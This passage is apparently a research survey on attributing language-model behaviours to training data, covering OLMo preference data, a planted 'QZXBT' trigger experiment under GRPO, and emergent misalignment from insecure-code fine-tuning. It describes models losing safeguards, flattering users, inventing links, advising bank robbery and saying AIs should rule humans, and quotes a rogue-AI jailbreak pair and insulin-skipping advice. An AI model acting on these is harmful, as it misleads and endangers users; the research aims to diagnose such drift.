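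Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on the 30,000 pairs worked better than removing the pairs. It reduced harmful answers by 78%, with a small loss on mathematics problems. Some of the extra reduction is expected, because a swapped pair teaches the model to refuse instead of just being absent from training. Swapping changes only the labels and not the text, so the same two responses can teach a model to comply or to refuse, depending on which one is labelled as chosen.

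For OLMo 2, those labels came from an earlier model, GPT-4o. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The highest-graded answer became the chosen response, and one of the others, picked at random, became the rejected response. At least part of the harmful behaviour therefore came from GPT-4o's grades.

Xiao and Aranguri also tried to identify which of the 20 models were most responsible. They counted how often each model's chosen responses appeared among the top 3,000 pairs, then dropped every pair that contained a response from the four models with the highest counts. Harmful answers fell by 84%. This comes close to attributing the behaviour to particular earlier models, but the evidence is weaker than the 84% drop makes it seem, partly because each ranking method picked a different four. If all 20 models had contributed equally, dropping any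 four would remove about 37% of the pairs, so some of the reduction may come from doing less DPO.

The 63% result is stronger evidence for similarity search than most of the earlier tests on Llama 2 and Mistral, because it measures what happened after retraining. However, the method needs a known behaviour to search for and a copy of the model from after the training being studied.

### Forecasting behaviour from the preference data

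Goodfire has since tried to remove both requirements with a method it calls predictive data debugging, described in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026). The method starts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as religious scripture or the stock phrases of a refusal.

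Before any DPO, the team runs the model over both responses in every preference pair and records which features are active. It groups features that tend to appear together, and groups pairs whose responses cover similar subjects, ignoring which response was chosen. Within each group of pairs, it measures how much more often a cluster of features appears in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones, then subtracts the same measure for the rest of the dataset. Otherwise, the labels could seem to favour a concept merely because chosen responses are longer and activate more features of every kind. The team keeps only the patterns that have the same direction in both halves when the data is split in two. Each remaining pattern is a prediction that DPO will strengthen or weaken a concept in a certain context.

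To test the forecasts, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on OLMo 3's SFT data, then used DPO to train it on OLMo 3's roughly 260,000 preference pairs, and compared its responses before and after DPO. The forecasts for whole clusters of features explained 90% of the variation in how much the clusters changed (R² = 0.9). Forecasts specific to particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58), which the team thinks is partly because each group of such prompts often makes up only about 0.1% of the data. Sun, Conmy and Engels used a related comparison of activations in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* to forecast how DPO would change OLMo 3's values.

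An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but the test prompts came from the preference dataset, and the team measured the outcome with the same features it used for the forecast. The result is better evidence of how the model's responses drift on average on familiar prompts than of how the model behaves in a new situation.

The method found problems that the team could confirm separately. It predicted that DPO would weaken the model's safeguards, and standard tests showed that the model became more willing to answer harmful requests. Many of the preference pairs responsible put the harmful request inside a story. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes one that casts the model as a rogue AI in a fictional world without ethics and asks it to find a dealer in an unnamed substance. DPO also taught the model to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics, although its overall sycophancy hardly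 changed. The model also learned to invent web links when asked about sensitive topics, and to write enthusiastic fan fiction about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond, a behaviour that developers would be unlikely to test for.

Finding the responsible data did not always lead to a fix. For the lost safeguards, the most consistent remedy across four models changed the reward instead of the data, subtracting an amount that depended on how strongly a response expressed the unwanted concept. For the physics flattery, the fan fiction, the invented links and an ability to recognise benchmark questions, the best remedy reduced each behaviour on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant.

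The fan fiction illustrates one reason for this. Bhalla and colleagues filtered the offending pairs out of the DPO data, but DPO still strengthened the behaviour somewhat. They then found a much larger cluster of similar examples in the SFT data, from the previous training stage. Their explanation is that the model had already learned the behaviour there, and related DPO pairs were enough to amplify it. A trait can also be spread too thinly through the data to filter. Blank, Ying and colleagues found this for the general sycophancy that OLMo 3 picks up in DPO (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026).

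Ai2 (2026), the institute that publishes OLMo, points out that all of this work depended on having the preference pairs and the intermediate versions of the model. Outside researchers couldn't repeat it on a model whose developer releases only the finished weights.

### The extra difficulty of reinforcement learning

Unlike preference pairs, the responses a model learns from in reinforcement learning (its rollouts) don't exist before training starts. Most attribution methods assume a fixed dataset, and *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains why reinforcement learning violates that assumption. A rollout changes the model's parameters, and the changed model then writes different rollouts. Removing a single rollout would therefore change much of the later training data too.

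Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by analysing one round of training at a time, because the rollouts are fixed within a round. They score each step of a rollout by how closely its gradient aligns with the gradient of the behaviour they want to explain. In simple navigation games, the most harmful steps tended to be ones that the algorithm had rated incorrectly, such as a move away from the goal that it had rated as good.

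Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, define the long-run effect instead. They imagine removing one use of a rollout, replaying the rest of training with fresh rollouts from the altered model, and measuring how the final model differs. To estimate this without the replay, they follow the small shift in the parameters, Δ, from one update to the next:

Δ(after) = A · Δ(before) + B · Δ(at the start of the round)

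The matrix A carries the shift forward as if the later rollouts stayed the same. It is the identity matrix minus a multiple of the Hessian, so the curvature of the loss determines how quickly the shift fades or grows. The matrix B accounts for the change in what the model writes. It multiplies the shift at the start of the round because the model produces the round's rollouts then.

Including B made almost no difference to the estimates for two simulated walking robots. For one robot, the estimates' correlation with the results of actual retraining was 0.191 without B and 0.192 with it. For the other, it was 0.218 either way. A plain comparison of gradients gave correlations of only 0.055 and 0.138. This is some evidence that attribution can ignore the feedback loop, but the test covered just two consecutive rounds, and even the best correlations were low. The loop could matter more for a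 habit that builds up over hundreds of rounds.

Researchers have mostly used such scores to make training more efficient. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, discard a language model's rollouts when their gradients point away from those of solutions people prefer. This filter improved results on most of their tests of mathematics, physics and everyday reasoning. But a filter can improve test results even if it can't identify which rollouts taught the model a particular behaviour.

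### A planted behaviour with a known cause

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) describes an experiment called BehaviorTrace, which planted a behaviour by rewarding certain rollouts and then tested whether gradient methods could find those rollouts.

The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the behaviour was writing the made-up word "QZXBT" in response to prompts containing another made-up word, "frobnitz". A short round of supervised training on ten examples introduced the association. Nautiyal then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. During the first 200 steps, a randomly chosen half of the rollouts received a bonus if they contained QZXBT. A good attribution method should rank the rollouts that earned this bonus highest.

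An earlier version of the experiment, in which the bonus was available throughout training, confirmed that these rollouts contributed to the behaviour. When Nautiyal retrained the model without them, the proportion of 20 test prompts for which it produced QZXBT fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs with different random seeds. In the first run, the model still produced QZXBT for about 65% of the prompts, because it had already learned the association from the ten supervised examples. Removing the same number of randomly chosen rollouts did not change the proportion in any run.

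Nautiyal then had each gradient method select as many rollouts as had earned the bonus, and checked what proportion of them were correct:

| Ranking method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity between gradients | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TracIn (gradient products added up over several checkpoints) | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Size of the gradient alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
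| Guessing | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

The third method picks the training steps with the largest gradients and uses no information about QZXBT, yet it did better than every targeted method on two of the three seeds. This makes the first two methods' results less impressive, even though they are right more than four times as often as guessing.

### Large gradients and fluent text

Gradient size works so well because of how GRPO scales rewards. For each group of responses to the same prompt, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four responses all earn 0, the group contributes no update. If one of them earns a bonus of 8, its scaled reward is about 1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58, and a bonus of 1 would give the same values. The size of a step's gradient therefore depends heavily on how many groups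 had any variation in reward, and the planted bonus was a major source of that variation. This means a method can find the steps where the bonus was active without detecting anything about the behaviour.

Nautiyal also recorded only one gradient for each step in this test, so all the rollouts in a step received the same score. Among the early steps in which the model learned anything, between 43% and 47% of rollouts earned the bonus, depending on the seed. Every method and a random ranking came within about three percentage points of those figures.

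Nautiyal computed a gradient for each rollout to separate rollouts within a step. The training logs held only hashes (codes computed from the text), so this analysis used new responses from a saved copy of the model. Each method's score was the probability that it would rank a response with QZXBT above one without it from the same group. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

This time the problem was fluency, the probability the model assigns to a piece of text. By the time the copy was saved, between 82% and 93% of responses contained QZXBT. Responses without it were unusual, so almost any measure of how typical a response was would also predict whether it contained QZXBT. On the third seed, average token probability scored 0.724, gradient size scored 0.721, and the better of two gradient-direction methods scored 0.669.

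Nautiyal next corrected the scores for fluency. Gradient direction then scored 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 on the three seeds, and gradient size scored 0.726, 0.524 and 0.737. Direction therefore seemed to work on the second seed but not the first, and size on the first but not the second. Generating new responses from the second model reduced the score for direction from 0.624 to 0.526, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Someone who ran the experiment once could therefore have reached either conclusion about direction. Training varied just as much with identical settings: the three models produced QZXBT for 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts.

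One result did hold on every seed. Nautiyal found that the gradient from the QZXBT tokens alone aligned with a target gradient taken from places where the word occurred naturally in responses, with cosine similarities of 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295. When the target instead used a reply with the word artificially placed at the start, the similarities were −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111. The gradient of a long response seems to obscure the contribution of a few relevant tokens, so attribution to individual words or passages may work better than attribution to whole rollouts.

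These results come from a single planted token in a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, and the problem with gradient size is partly specific to how GRPO scales rewards. But the test was easy in some ways, because the cause was concentrated in the first 200 steps and a text search for QZXBT would have found nearly all the responsible rollouts. Deference to the user has no such marker and affects the whole response, so there is little reason to expect gradient methods to do better with it. Nautiyal tested only gradient methods, so it is not known whether the activation-difference method would do better in reinforcement learning.

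### When the earlier model supplies only rewards

A predecessor can shape its successor in reinforcement learning just by scoring its responses. In that case, the successor writes all the responses it learns from, so searching the training data for the predecessor's style would find nothing, and even a perfect ranking of rollouts would return only the successor's text. Finding the predecessor's influence requires examining the scores.

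Under GRPO, a response's score matters only relative to the other scores for the same prompt. If a predecessor gave every answer to a political question an extra point, this would not affect the successor's training, but giving the point only to answers on one side could shift the successor's politics. To trace this shift, a developer would need to save every response in each group with its score, including low-scoring ones, so the hashes in Nautiyal's logs would not be enough.

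To test whether the predecessor's scores caused the behaviour, researchers could replace them with another judge's and train again from the same starting model. Swapping the labels on OLMo 2's preference pairs was a simple version of this test, because it changed only the judgements and not the text. In reinforcement learning, the text would change too, because the two models would soon write different responses. Researchers would therefore have to compare whole training runs, and they would need several because the planted behaviour varied between 40% and 100% across runs with the same settings.

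Attribution can also target the judge instead. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2025) does this by adapting influence functions to reinforcement learning from human preferences. It uses the loss of the reward model, which learns to predict which response people prefer, to attribute behaviour to the comparisons that trained that model. This could help explain why a predecessor scores responses as it does, but it doesn't show which of those scores changed the successor.

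OpenAI has traced one of ChatGPT's habits to a training reward. Mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI found that a reward used to train this personality had favoured metaphors about creatures, and that the habit had spread to ChatGPT's other modes. Comparing one personality with the rest was enough to point to the reward, without scoring any individual rollout.

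OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, according to its *Where the goblins came from*. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. Because OpenAI changed both the reward and the data, a drop in goblin mentions in later models would not show how much of the habit had come from each.

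## Where the OLMo 3 model gets its values

Most of the searches described so far start from one behaviour and look for its source. Sun, Conmy and Engels instead measured 265 values after each stage in the training of OLMo 3 7B Instruct, the 7-billion-parameter chat model, and then tried to predict the changes from the training data alone. They presented the work as a short conference paper, and *Where do LLM values come from* is a longer account of the same project.

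### A test built from dilemmas

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) originally built the test in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* to find gaps in the documents that set out how a company's models should behave. They started from the 3,307 values that Huang and colleagues had found in Claude's conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had three models write requests that set the two values in a pair against each other. In one request, the user wants an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson, which sets "responsible creativity" against "moral instruction". The models also wrote versions of each request in which the user clearly leans towards one of the values, bringing the total to more than 410,000 requests.

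Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a rubric of 14 sample strategies for answering, seven for each of the two values, ranging from strongly opposing the value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). A judge model then matched each real answer to the nearest strategy. Zhang and colleagues merged the thousands of narrow values into 265 broader ones. They also picked out 43,960 varied requests on which the twelve models disagreed strongly, and Sun and colleagues gave these requests to OLMo 3.

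Choosing requests on which models disagree makes it easier to tell the models apart, but those requests are unlike most of what people ask a chatbot. The test also depends heavily on Claude. The list of values comes from Claude's conversations and the rubrics come from a Claude model, so a value that Claude never expresses can't appear in the results.

*Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* (Tim Hua et al., 2026) gives an example of how the grading works. A user who claims to be helping the police with a child abuse case asks how to recover deleted files from a hard drive. The two values being compared are "legal justice" and "experience sharing". Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical guidance, and the judge gave its answer 2 out of 6 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing. Legal justice therefore won, although the answer scored below the middle of the scale on both values.

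### From contests to a ranking

There are 34,980 possible pairs among 265 values, so the test has only slightly more than one request per pair. Sun and colleagues needed a way to compare values that may never have met directly, and like Hua and colleagues they used a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank players from the results of their matches. Each value gets a score s, and the chance that value A beats value B depends only on the gap between their scores:

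P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Suppose honesty beats tact in three contests out of four, and tact beats humour in three out of four. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a score gap of about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3. Honesty then scores 2.2 above humour, which corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. The model therefore predicts that honesty would beat humour 90% of the time, even if no request set the two against each other. Real results are never this consistent, so the fitting procedure finds the scores that best match all the contests together.

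Adding the same number to every score leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the scale has no absolute zero and a value can rise or fall only relative to the others. If a model came to care more about all 265 values equally, the ranking would not change. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) notes that its own Bradley-Terry scores also have no absolute zero.

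A single ranking also describes some models much better than others. Hua and colleagues fitted scores to 90% of the contests and used them to predict the remaining 10%. Guessing would get 50% right, and their predictions were right 88.1% of the time for Grok 4 but only 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini. They used about 3,300 narrow values, so each appeared in fewer than 30 contests on average, which may account for some of the errors. They also had an automated auditor hold longer conversations with four of the better-predicted models. The ranking was better than chance at predicting which of two values would come out ahead in those conversations, especially when their scores were far apart.

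### Changes at each stage

OLMo 3 7B Instruct goes through two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, first on reasoning data and then on chat data, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues ran the test on the pretrained model and again after each of these four steps.

The pretrained model ranked safety-related values low, which is unsurprising for a model that simply continues the text and so tends to comply with harmful requests. Both rounds of fine-tuning raised values such as "trauma responsiveness" and "age & developmental appropriateness", which Sun and colleagues attribute to the safety examples in the fine-tuning data. DPO then lowered the safety-related values and raised others such as "luxury", "goal orientation" and "sexual freedom & pleasure", so the final model does not give safety much priority.

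Chat fine-tuning and DPO changed the ranking most, and reinforcement learning changed it least. Sun and colleagues suspect this is because that last stage rewarded only answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. That may not be the whole explanation, because the OLMo team also used a language model to score open-ended chat during reinforcement learning.

The fall in safety during DPO is well supported. Bhalla and colleagues found it in their Llama model and in three others, including OLMo 3 7B. They also found that the models refused harmless requests less often after DPO. The preference data therefore seems to have made the models less likely to refuse requests in general, which is a simpler change than a shift in dozens of values.

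### Refusal as a common cause

Sun and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the test itself, where the answer that most strongly favours a value is often a refusal. Refusing a request for copyrighted text, for instance, counts as strong support for "intellectual property rights". A model that refuses a lot will then appear to care about intellectual property, the protection of children and many other things. If DPO makes it refuse less, all of these values will appear to weaken together, even if nothing else has changed.

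To remove this effect, Sun and colleagues generated a second version of the test, with requests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not refuse and sample answers that contained no refusals. Values that had depended on refusal in the old test still tended to move together in the new one, though less strongly. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign of a broader "safety" factor that affects how a model answers as well as whether it answers. This is plausible, but the new test may not fully remove the effect of refusals, because OLMo 3 might refuse some requests that Claude accepts.

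They conclude that most of the change in OLMo 3's values during DPO comes from its lower tendency to refuse. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found something comparable in models whose pretraining had ended on different kinds of text. The difference in refusal held up under two separate ways of detecting refusals. An apparent difference in sycophancy reversed when the researchers changed how they scored agreement, and differences in other traits had no consistent direction.

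Some evidence also suggests that refusal works separately from other values. Hua and colleagues rewrote borderline requests to appeal to values that a model ranked highly, but this did not make refusals less common across the four models they tested. If models refused by weighing one value against another, appealing to a favoured value should have made some difference. Training may instead have taught them something closer to a rule, in which case a ranking of their values would not help find the source of their refusals.

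### Predicting the change from the data

Sun and colleagues then asked whether someone could have predicted these changes using only the dataset and the model as it was before training on that dataset.

For DPO, they represented each preference pair i by dᵢ, the same chosen-minus-rejected activation vector that Xiao and Aranguri used. They also used the sample answers in the rubrics to find a direction uᵥ for each value v. The prediction for a value is the average projection of the dataset onto its direction:

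predicted change in v = average over all pairs of (dᵢ · uᵥ)

The directions may share a component that almost any dataset would point along, so a positive result does not by itself mean that the value will rise. Sun and colleagues therefore compared only the order of the predictions with the order of the actual changes. For OLMo 3's DPO stage, the rank correlation was 0.741 (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship).

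They tried the same approach on other models and datasets, and with gradients or text embeddings in place of activations. Text embeddings are vectors from a separate model that represent what a text is about. Supervised fine-tuning has no rejected response, so the activation method compared the response in the dataset with the one the model would have given on its own. Activations worked better for DPO, and embeddings worked better for supervised fine-tuning except on narrow data. Training OLMo 3 on buggy code lowered some of its safety-related values. Activations predicted this moderately well, but embeddings could not because the prompts look like ordinary programming questions.

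The correlation of 0.741 is good, but it is less informative than a correlation across 265 separate values would normally be, because the directions for the values overlap heavily. Two main axes, one running from safe to unsafe and the other from emotion to logic, capture much of the variation, and predictions from the main axes alone were sometimes slightly better than predictions from the full directions. A method that correctly detected that the data discourages refusal would get much of the order right, even without detecting anything about luxury or trauma. Sun and colleagues say their method is probably doing this for DPO, although in some of their other experiments it predicted more than refusal could explain. They call their overall results somewhat inconclusive.

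### Why 1% of the data is enough

Using a random 1% of a dataset gave much the same predictions as using all of it. Sun and colleagues infer that whatever gives the model its values is spread throughout the data.

The arithmetic of the method makes this less surprising. The average of many projections onto a direction is the same as the projection of the average:

average of (dᵢ · uᵥ) = (average of dᵢ) · uᵥ

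The method reduces the whole dataset to a single vector, the average difference between chosen and rejected responses. A 1% sample of OLMo 3's roughly 260,000 preference pairs contains about 2,600 pairs, and the random error in their average is only about 2% of the typical spread between individual pairs. The sample would give a good estimate even if only one pair in twenty were relevant to values, because about one in twenty of the sampled pairs would be relevant too. So the result rules out a few dozen pairs accounting for most of the prediction, but it doesn't show that the influence is spread evenly.

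Training on 1% of the data would not necessarily have the same effect as training on all of it. When Sun and colleagues repeated DPO with 16,000 pairs, the values changed less than they had with the full dataset. A sample can also miss rare kinds of examples entirely. Some of the groups of prompts that Bhalla and colleagues linked to odd behaviours make up about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs, so a 1% sample would include only two or three pairs from each of these groups.

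### Where the predictions fail

The clearest failure involved the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, a preference dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. Its chosen responses are safer than its rejected ones, so the method predicted that DPO would make OLMo 3 safer, but the model became less safe. The method compares the two responses only with each other, while Sun and colleagues explain the result by comparing both with what OLMo 3 would have written itself. If the model's own answer would rate 8 out of 10 for safety, the chosen answer 3 and the rejected answer 1, the pair seems to favour safety even though both responses are far less safe than the model's own.

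The predictions also failed for OLMo 3's own two rounds of supervised fine-tuning. The method does use the model's own answers for these rounds, but they may be the wrong baseline when training starts from a pretrained model or changes a model so much that it loses its earlier way of answering.

Another experiment shows that the effect of preference data also depends on the starting model. Sun and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on the 16,000 preference pairs twice, once with the original labels and once with the chosen and rejected labels swapped. The differences between the paired responses were the same size in both cases. With swapped labels, the values that depend on refusal rose clearly. With the original labels, the changes were smaller and harder to predict. Apparently, it was easier to reinforce the model's earlier safety training than to undo it. The dataset alone cannot explain this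 asymmetry, so anyone who predicts equal and opposite changes will misjudge the size of at least one.

The method does not predict the size of an effect. For example, it was used to compare how three sets of bad advice, on finance, medicine and sport, affected a Llama model. All three lie in nearly the same direction relative to the values, and the resulting models had similar rankings, but the predictions did not indicate that these models would become openly misaligned.

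### The problem with a list of top examples

Sun and colleagues turned to prediction because they doubt that ranking training examples can explain a change in values. For the OLMo 3 model that validated a user's psychotic beliefs, the preferred response complied in the top-ranked pair and refused in the bottom-ranked pair. Every behaviour has a most influential example, and finding it doesn't explain why the examples with the opposite effect didn't prevail.

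The paper mentions two possible explanations. The prompt about psychosis may have been more similar to the pairs that favoured complying than to those that favoured refusing. Or the model may have learned a general trait, such as being helpful and not refusing, from the data as a whole. A ranked list can't distinguish between these explanations.

The argument is convincing against reading only the top of a list. Among 1,000 pairs with equally strong effects, 600 might be in favour of complying and 400 against. Reversing those numbers would leave the top ten and bottom ten looking exactly the same, but the model would learn the opposite lesson. The lesson depends on the total effect, which can only be found by counting every pair.

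Attribution scores can still be useful, because one can add them up. The prediction method does almost that when it averages the scores of all the pairs, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that any attribution method could be turned into a prediction this way. A ranking can also be useful without explaining why one side won. For example, removing the pairs at the top of Xiao and Aranguri's list reduced harmful answers.

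Sun and colleagues tested how much the combined effect of a dataset's examples matters by training on half of the dataset at a time. Fine-tuning OLMo 3 on only the safer half of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, made it safer than fine-tuning on the whole collection did. Similarly, DPO on only the less safe half of HH-RLHF's helpfulness data made it even less safe than DPO on all of that data did. Evidently, the opposing examples in the full datasets had limited the change. But training on only the opposing half produced weaker and less predictable changes, so adding up the examples' effects doesn't fully explain the results.

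### Models whose values barely moved in preference training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about DPO. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and tracked their stances on 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. At regular points in training, the models answered each of 550 questions five times, and GPT-4o judged how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic.

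Supervised fine-tuning set the models' stances, mostly in its early steps. On immigration, training the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and that probability was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by an older OpenAI model, hardly changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive one by 0.15. These shifts match the leanings of the datasets, as about 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations are neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca are supportive.

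Much of WildChat's apparent neutrality consists of refusals to answer. In a sample of 500 neutral conversations, 62% were refusals, which Bhatia and colleagues trace to GPT-3.5, the model that wrote the answers. GPT-3.5's habit of declining to answer thus reappeared in later models as apparent neutrality about immigration, so refusal confounds this test too.

Preference training on two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, then changed the model's values little. Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift as minimal. That is fair for DPO, since the largest change they list for abortion, immigration and climate policy after training on UltraFeedback was 0.13. The description fits SimPO, a related method, less well because it raised support for action on climate change by 0.27.

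They suspected that the data was the cause, because the chosen and rejected responses in these datasets usually take nearly the same stance and differ mainly in style. To test this, they had a Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. DPO on these pairs changed the smallest Llama model's stances substantially. On immigration, support rose by 0.53 when the supportive answers were the chosen ones, and opposition rose by 0.46 when the labels were reversed. The corresponding changes on abortion were 0.84 and 0.90. With the same data, PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, had almost no effect on this model.

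This may explain part of the disagreement with the OLMo 3 results. Ettinger and colleagues found that a strong contrast between the chosen and rejected responses was critical to getting improvements from DPO, so they built that contrast into OLMo 3's preference data. They wanted a contrast in quality, but Ai2 notes that in some pairs the preferred response also complied with a harmful request while the rejected one discouraged answering. For refusal, these pairs have the kind of gap that Bhatia and colleagues had to create artificially.

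The data can't be the whole explanation, though, because both studies used HH-RLHF. Training on it hardly changed the stances of the Llama and Qwen models, yet DPO on its harmlessness data made OLMo 3 less safe. One possible reason is that OLMo 3 had been through explicit safety training and so had more caution to lose. Another is that the tests measure different things, since a model can keep the same opinion on immigration while becoming more willing to help with a risky request. The sizes of the changes aren't comparable either, because one test measures probabilities and the other measures positions in a ranking with no fixed zero.

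The two studies agree that supervised fine-tuning is important, and Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) supports them with evidence from a commercial model. Most of Gemini's safety-related properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team did not expect this result and warns that it may not apply to other models or future versions of Gemini.

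## Which examples make a fine-tuned model broadly misaligned

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to write code with security holes that the user had not asked for. When asked about other subjects, the models sometimes gave harmful answers, such as advising the user to rob a bank for quick money or saying that AIs should rule humans. Broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data is called emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) recounts that fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as teaching material.

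Emergent misalignment is a convenient test for attribution because researchers choose the bad data and know exactly which examples are bad. It is also a demanding test, because a flawed database query and advice to rob a bank share no words or subject, and a search for similar text would not connect them.

Reddy and colleagues collected harmful answers from a Qwen model and a Mistral model that fine-tuning on insecure code had misaligned. They then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples by how closely each example's gradient matched the gradients of those answers. A random insecure example outscored a random secure one 86.5% of the time for Mistral but only 60.4% of the time for Qwen, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

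Scores from before fine-tuning would not have given a useful warning, since the figures were only 43.1% and 55.2%. When the misaligned Qwen model scored the examples against Mistral's harmful answers, the figure fell to 24.7%, so secure code usually scored higher. The misaligned models had also trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones, which alone could make the gradients differ. The evidence for a link between the code and the harmful answers is therefore fairly weak, at least for Qwen.

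### Attribution to a trait instead of an answer

In a standard influence function, every word of the chosen answer contributes to the gradient. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a misaligned model, asked about revenge, recommends buying a weapon on the black market. The answer also mentions identity verification, privacy and freedom of speech laws. The standard influence function traced the answer to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food.

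Their method, also called Concept Influence, measures a trait instead. Let a(x, θ) be the activations of one layer when a model with parameters θ reads the text x, and let v be an activation direction for a trait such as "evil". The output in the influence formula becomes

f(θ) = v · a(x, θ)

The rest of the formula stays the same, including the EK-FAC approximation. An example now scores highly if training on it would move the model's activations further along v, regardless of what the model then writes. For the revenge answer, the most influential groups were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

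The answer still affects the ranking somewhat, because it supplies the text x on which the method measures the trait. The method also depends on v measuring the trait well. If the direction for "evil" partly tracked an aggressive tone, the method would find examples that teach that tone.

Computing these scores for 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds, about as long as standard influence functions, even without the time needed to approximate the inverse Hessian. Kowal and colleagues show that two much cheaper methods are rough approximations of theirs. They first replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, which ignores curvature. They then ignore how the activations depend on the individual parameters. What remains is the product of v and the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training response more likely. The difference between two activations can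 stand in for that direction:

score = v · (activation for the training response − activation for the model's own response)

This method, called the projection difference, comes from Anthropic's work on persona vectors and resembles the comparison that Sun and colleagues used for supervised fine-tuning. It took 142 seconds. An even simpler method, the vector filter, leaves out the model's own response and took 57 seconds. However, it can give a high score to a response that the model would have written anyway, and the model would learn little from such a response.

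These simplifications are drastic, so the derivation explains why the less compute-intensive methods might work but doesn't guarantee that they will. Checking whether they do requires retraining.

### Retraining on the selected examples

Kowal and colleagues used four datasets, each half benign and half misaligned. The misaligned halves contained extreme political opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to school math problems. One piece of medical advice was that a person with diabetes could skip every third dose of insulin. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on these mixtures with LoRA and used a judge model to rate the results for evil and sycophancy.

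They then ranked the examples, removed either the most or the least influential ones, and retrained. Removing the most influential examples substantially reduced the trait, while removing the least influential ones increased it. Concept Influence worked best for Qwen's evil score on all four datasets. The methods that need less compute were competitive for opinions and medical advice, where the training data is fairly close to the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data. The ranking of the methods also varied by model and trait. For example, the projection difference worked best for Qwen's sycophancy on opinions and medical advice.

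Training on only the top-ranked 10 to 20% of the examples could make a model more evil than training on all of them. For insecure code, Kowal and colleagues reported an evil score of roughly 1% with the full dataset and around 10% with the selected examples. This may be partly because half of the full dataset is benign and a good ranking leaves most of that half out. The result shows that a small part of a mixture can cause most of the harm, but it doesn't separate the effect of choosing the worst of the bad examples from the effect of dropping the benign ones.

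The methods were also useful on ordinary data. Training a Qwen2 base model on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people, raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The vector filter, which takes the least compute of the methods, gave the best result here. Training on only the 5% of the data it rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8.

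Activations also work well for finding harmful examples hidden among ordinary ones. Li, Zhao and colleagues, who had earlier reported that influence functions perform poorly on fine-tuned models, compared examples by their activations and the gradients of those activations in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025). For Llama 2, the researchers had planted 99.6% of the top 100 examples this method found, compared with 42.5% for LESS, the best of the methods based on parameter gradients. The test doesn't show whether a method can identify which harmful examples matter most.

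### Differences among bad examples

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) removed that ambiguity by using datasets that contained only bad advice. The datasets covered cars, careers and education, with 5,900 training examples each. Most of the experiments used the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 after supervised fine-tuning. The team asked each fine-tuned model 44 questions, ten times each, and a judge rated how well the answers agreed with human values.

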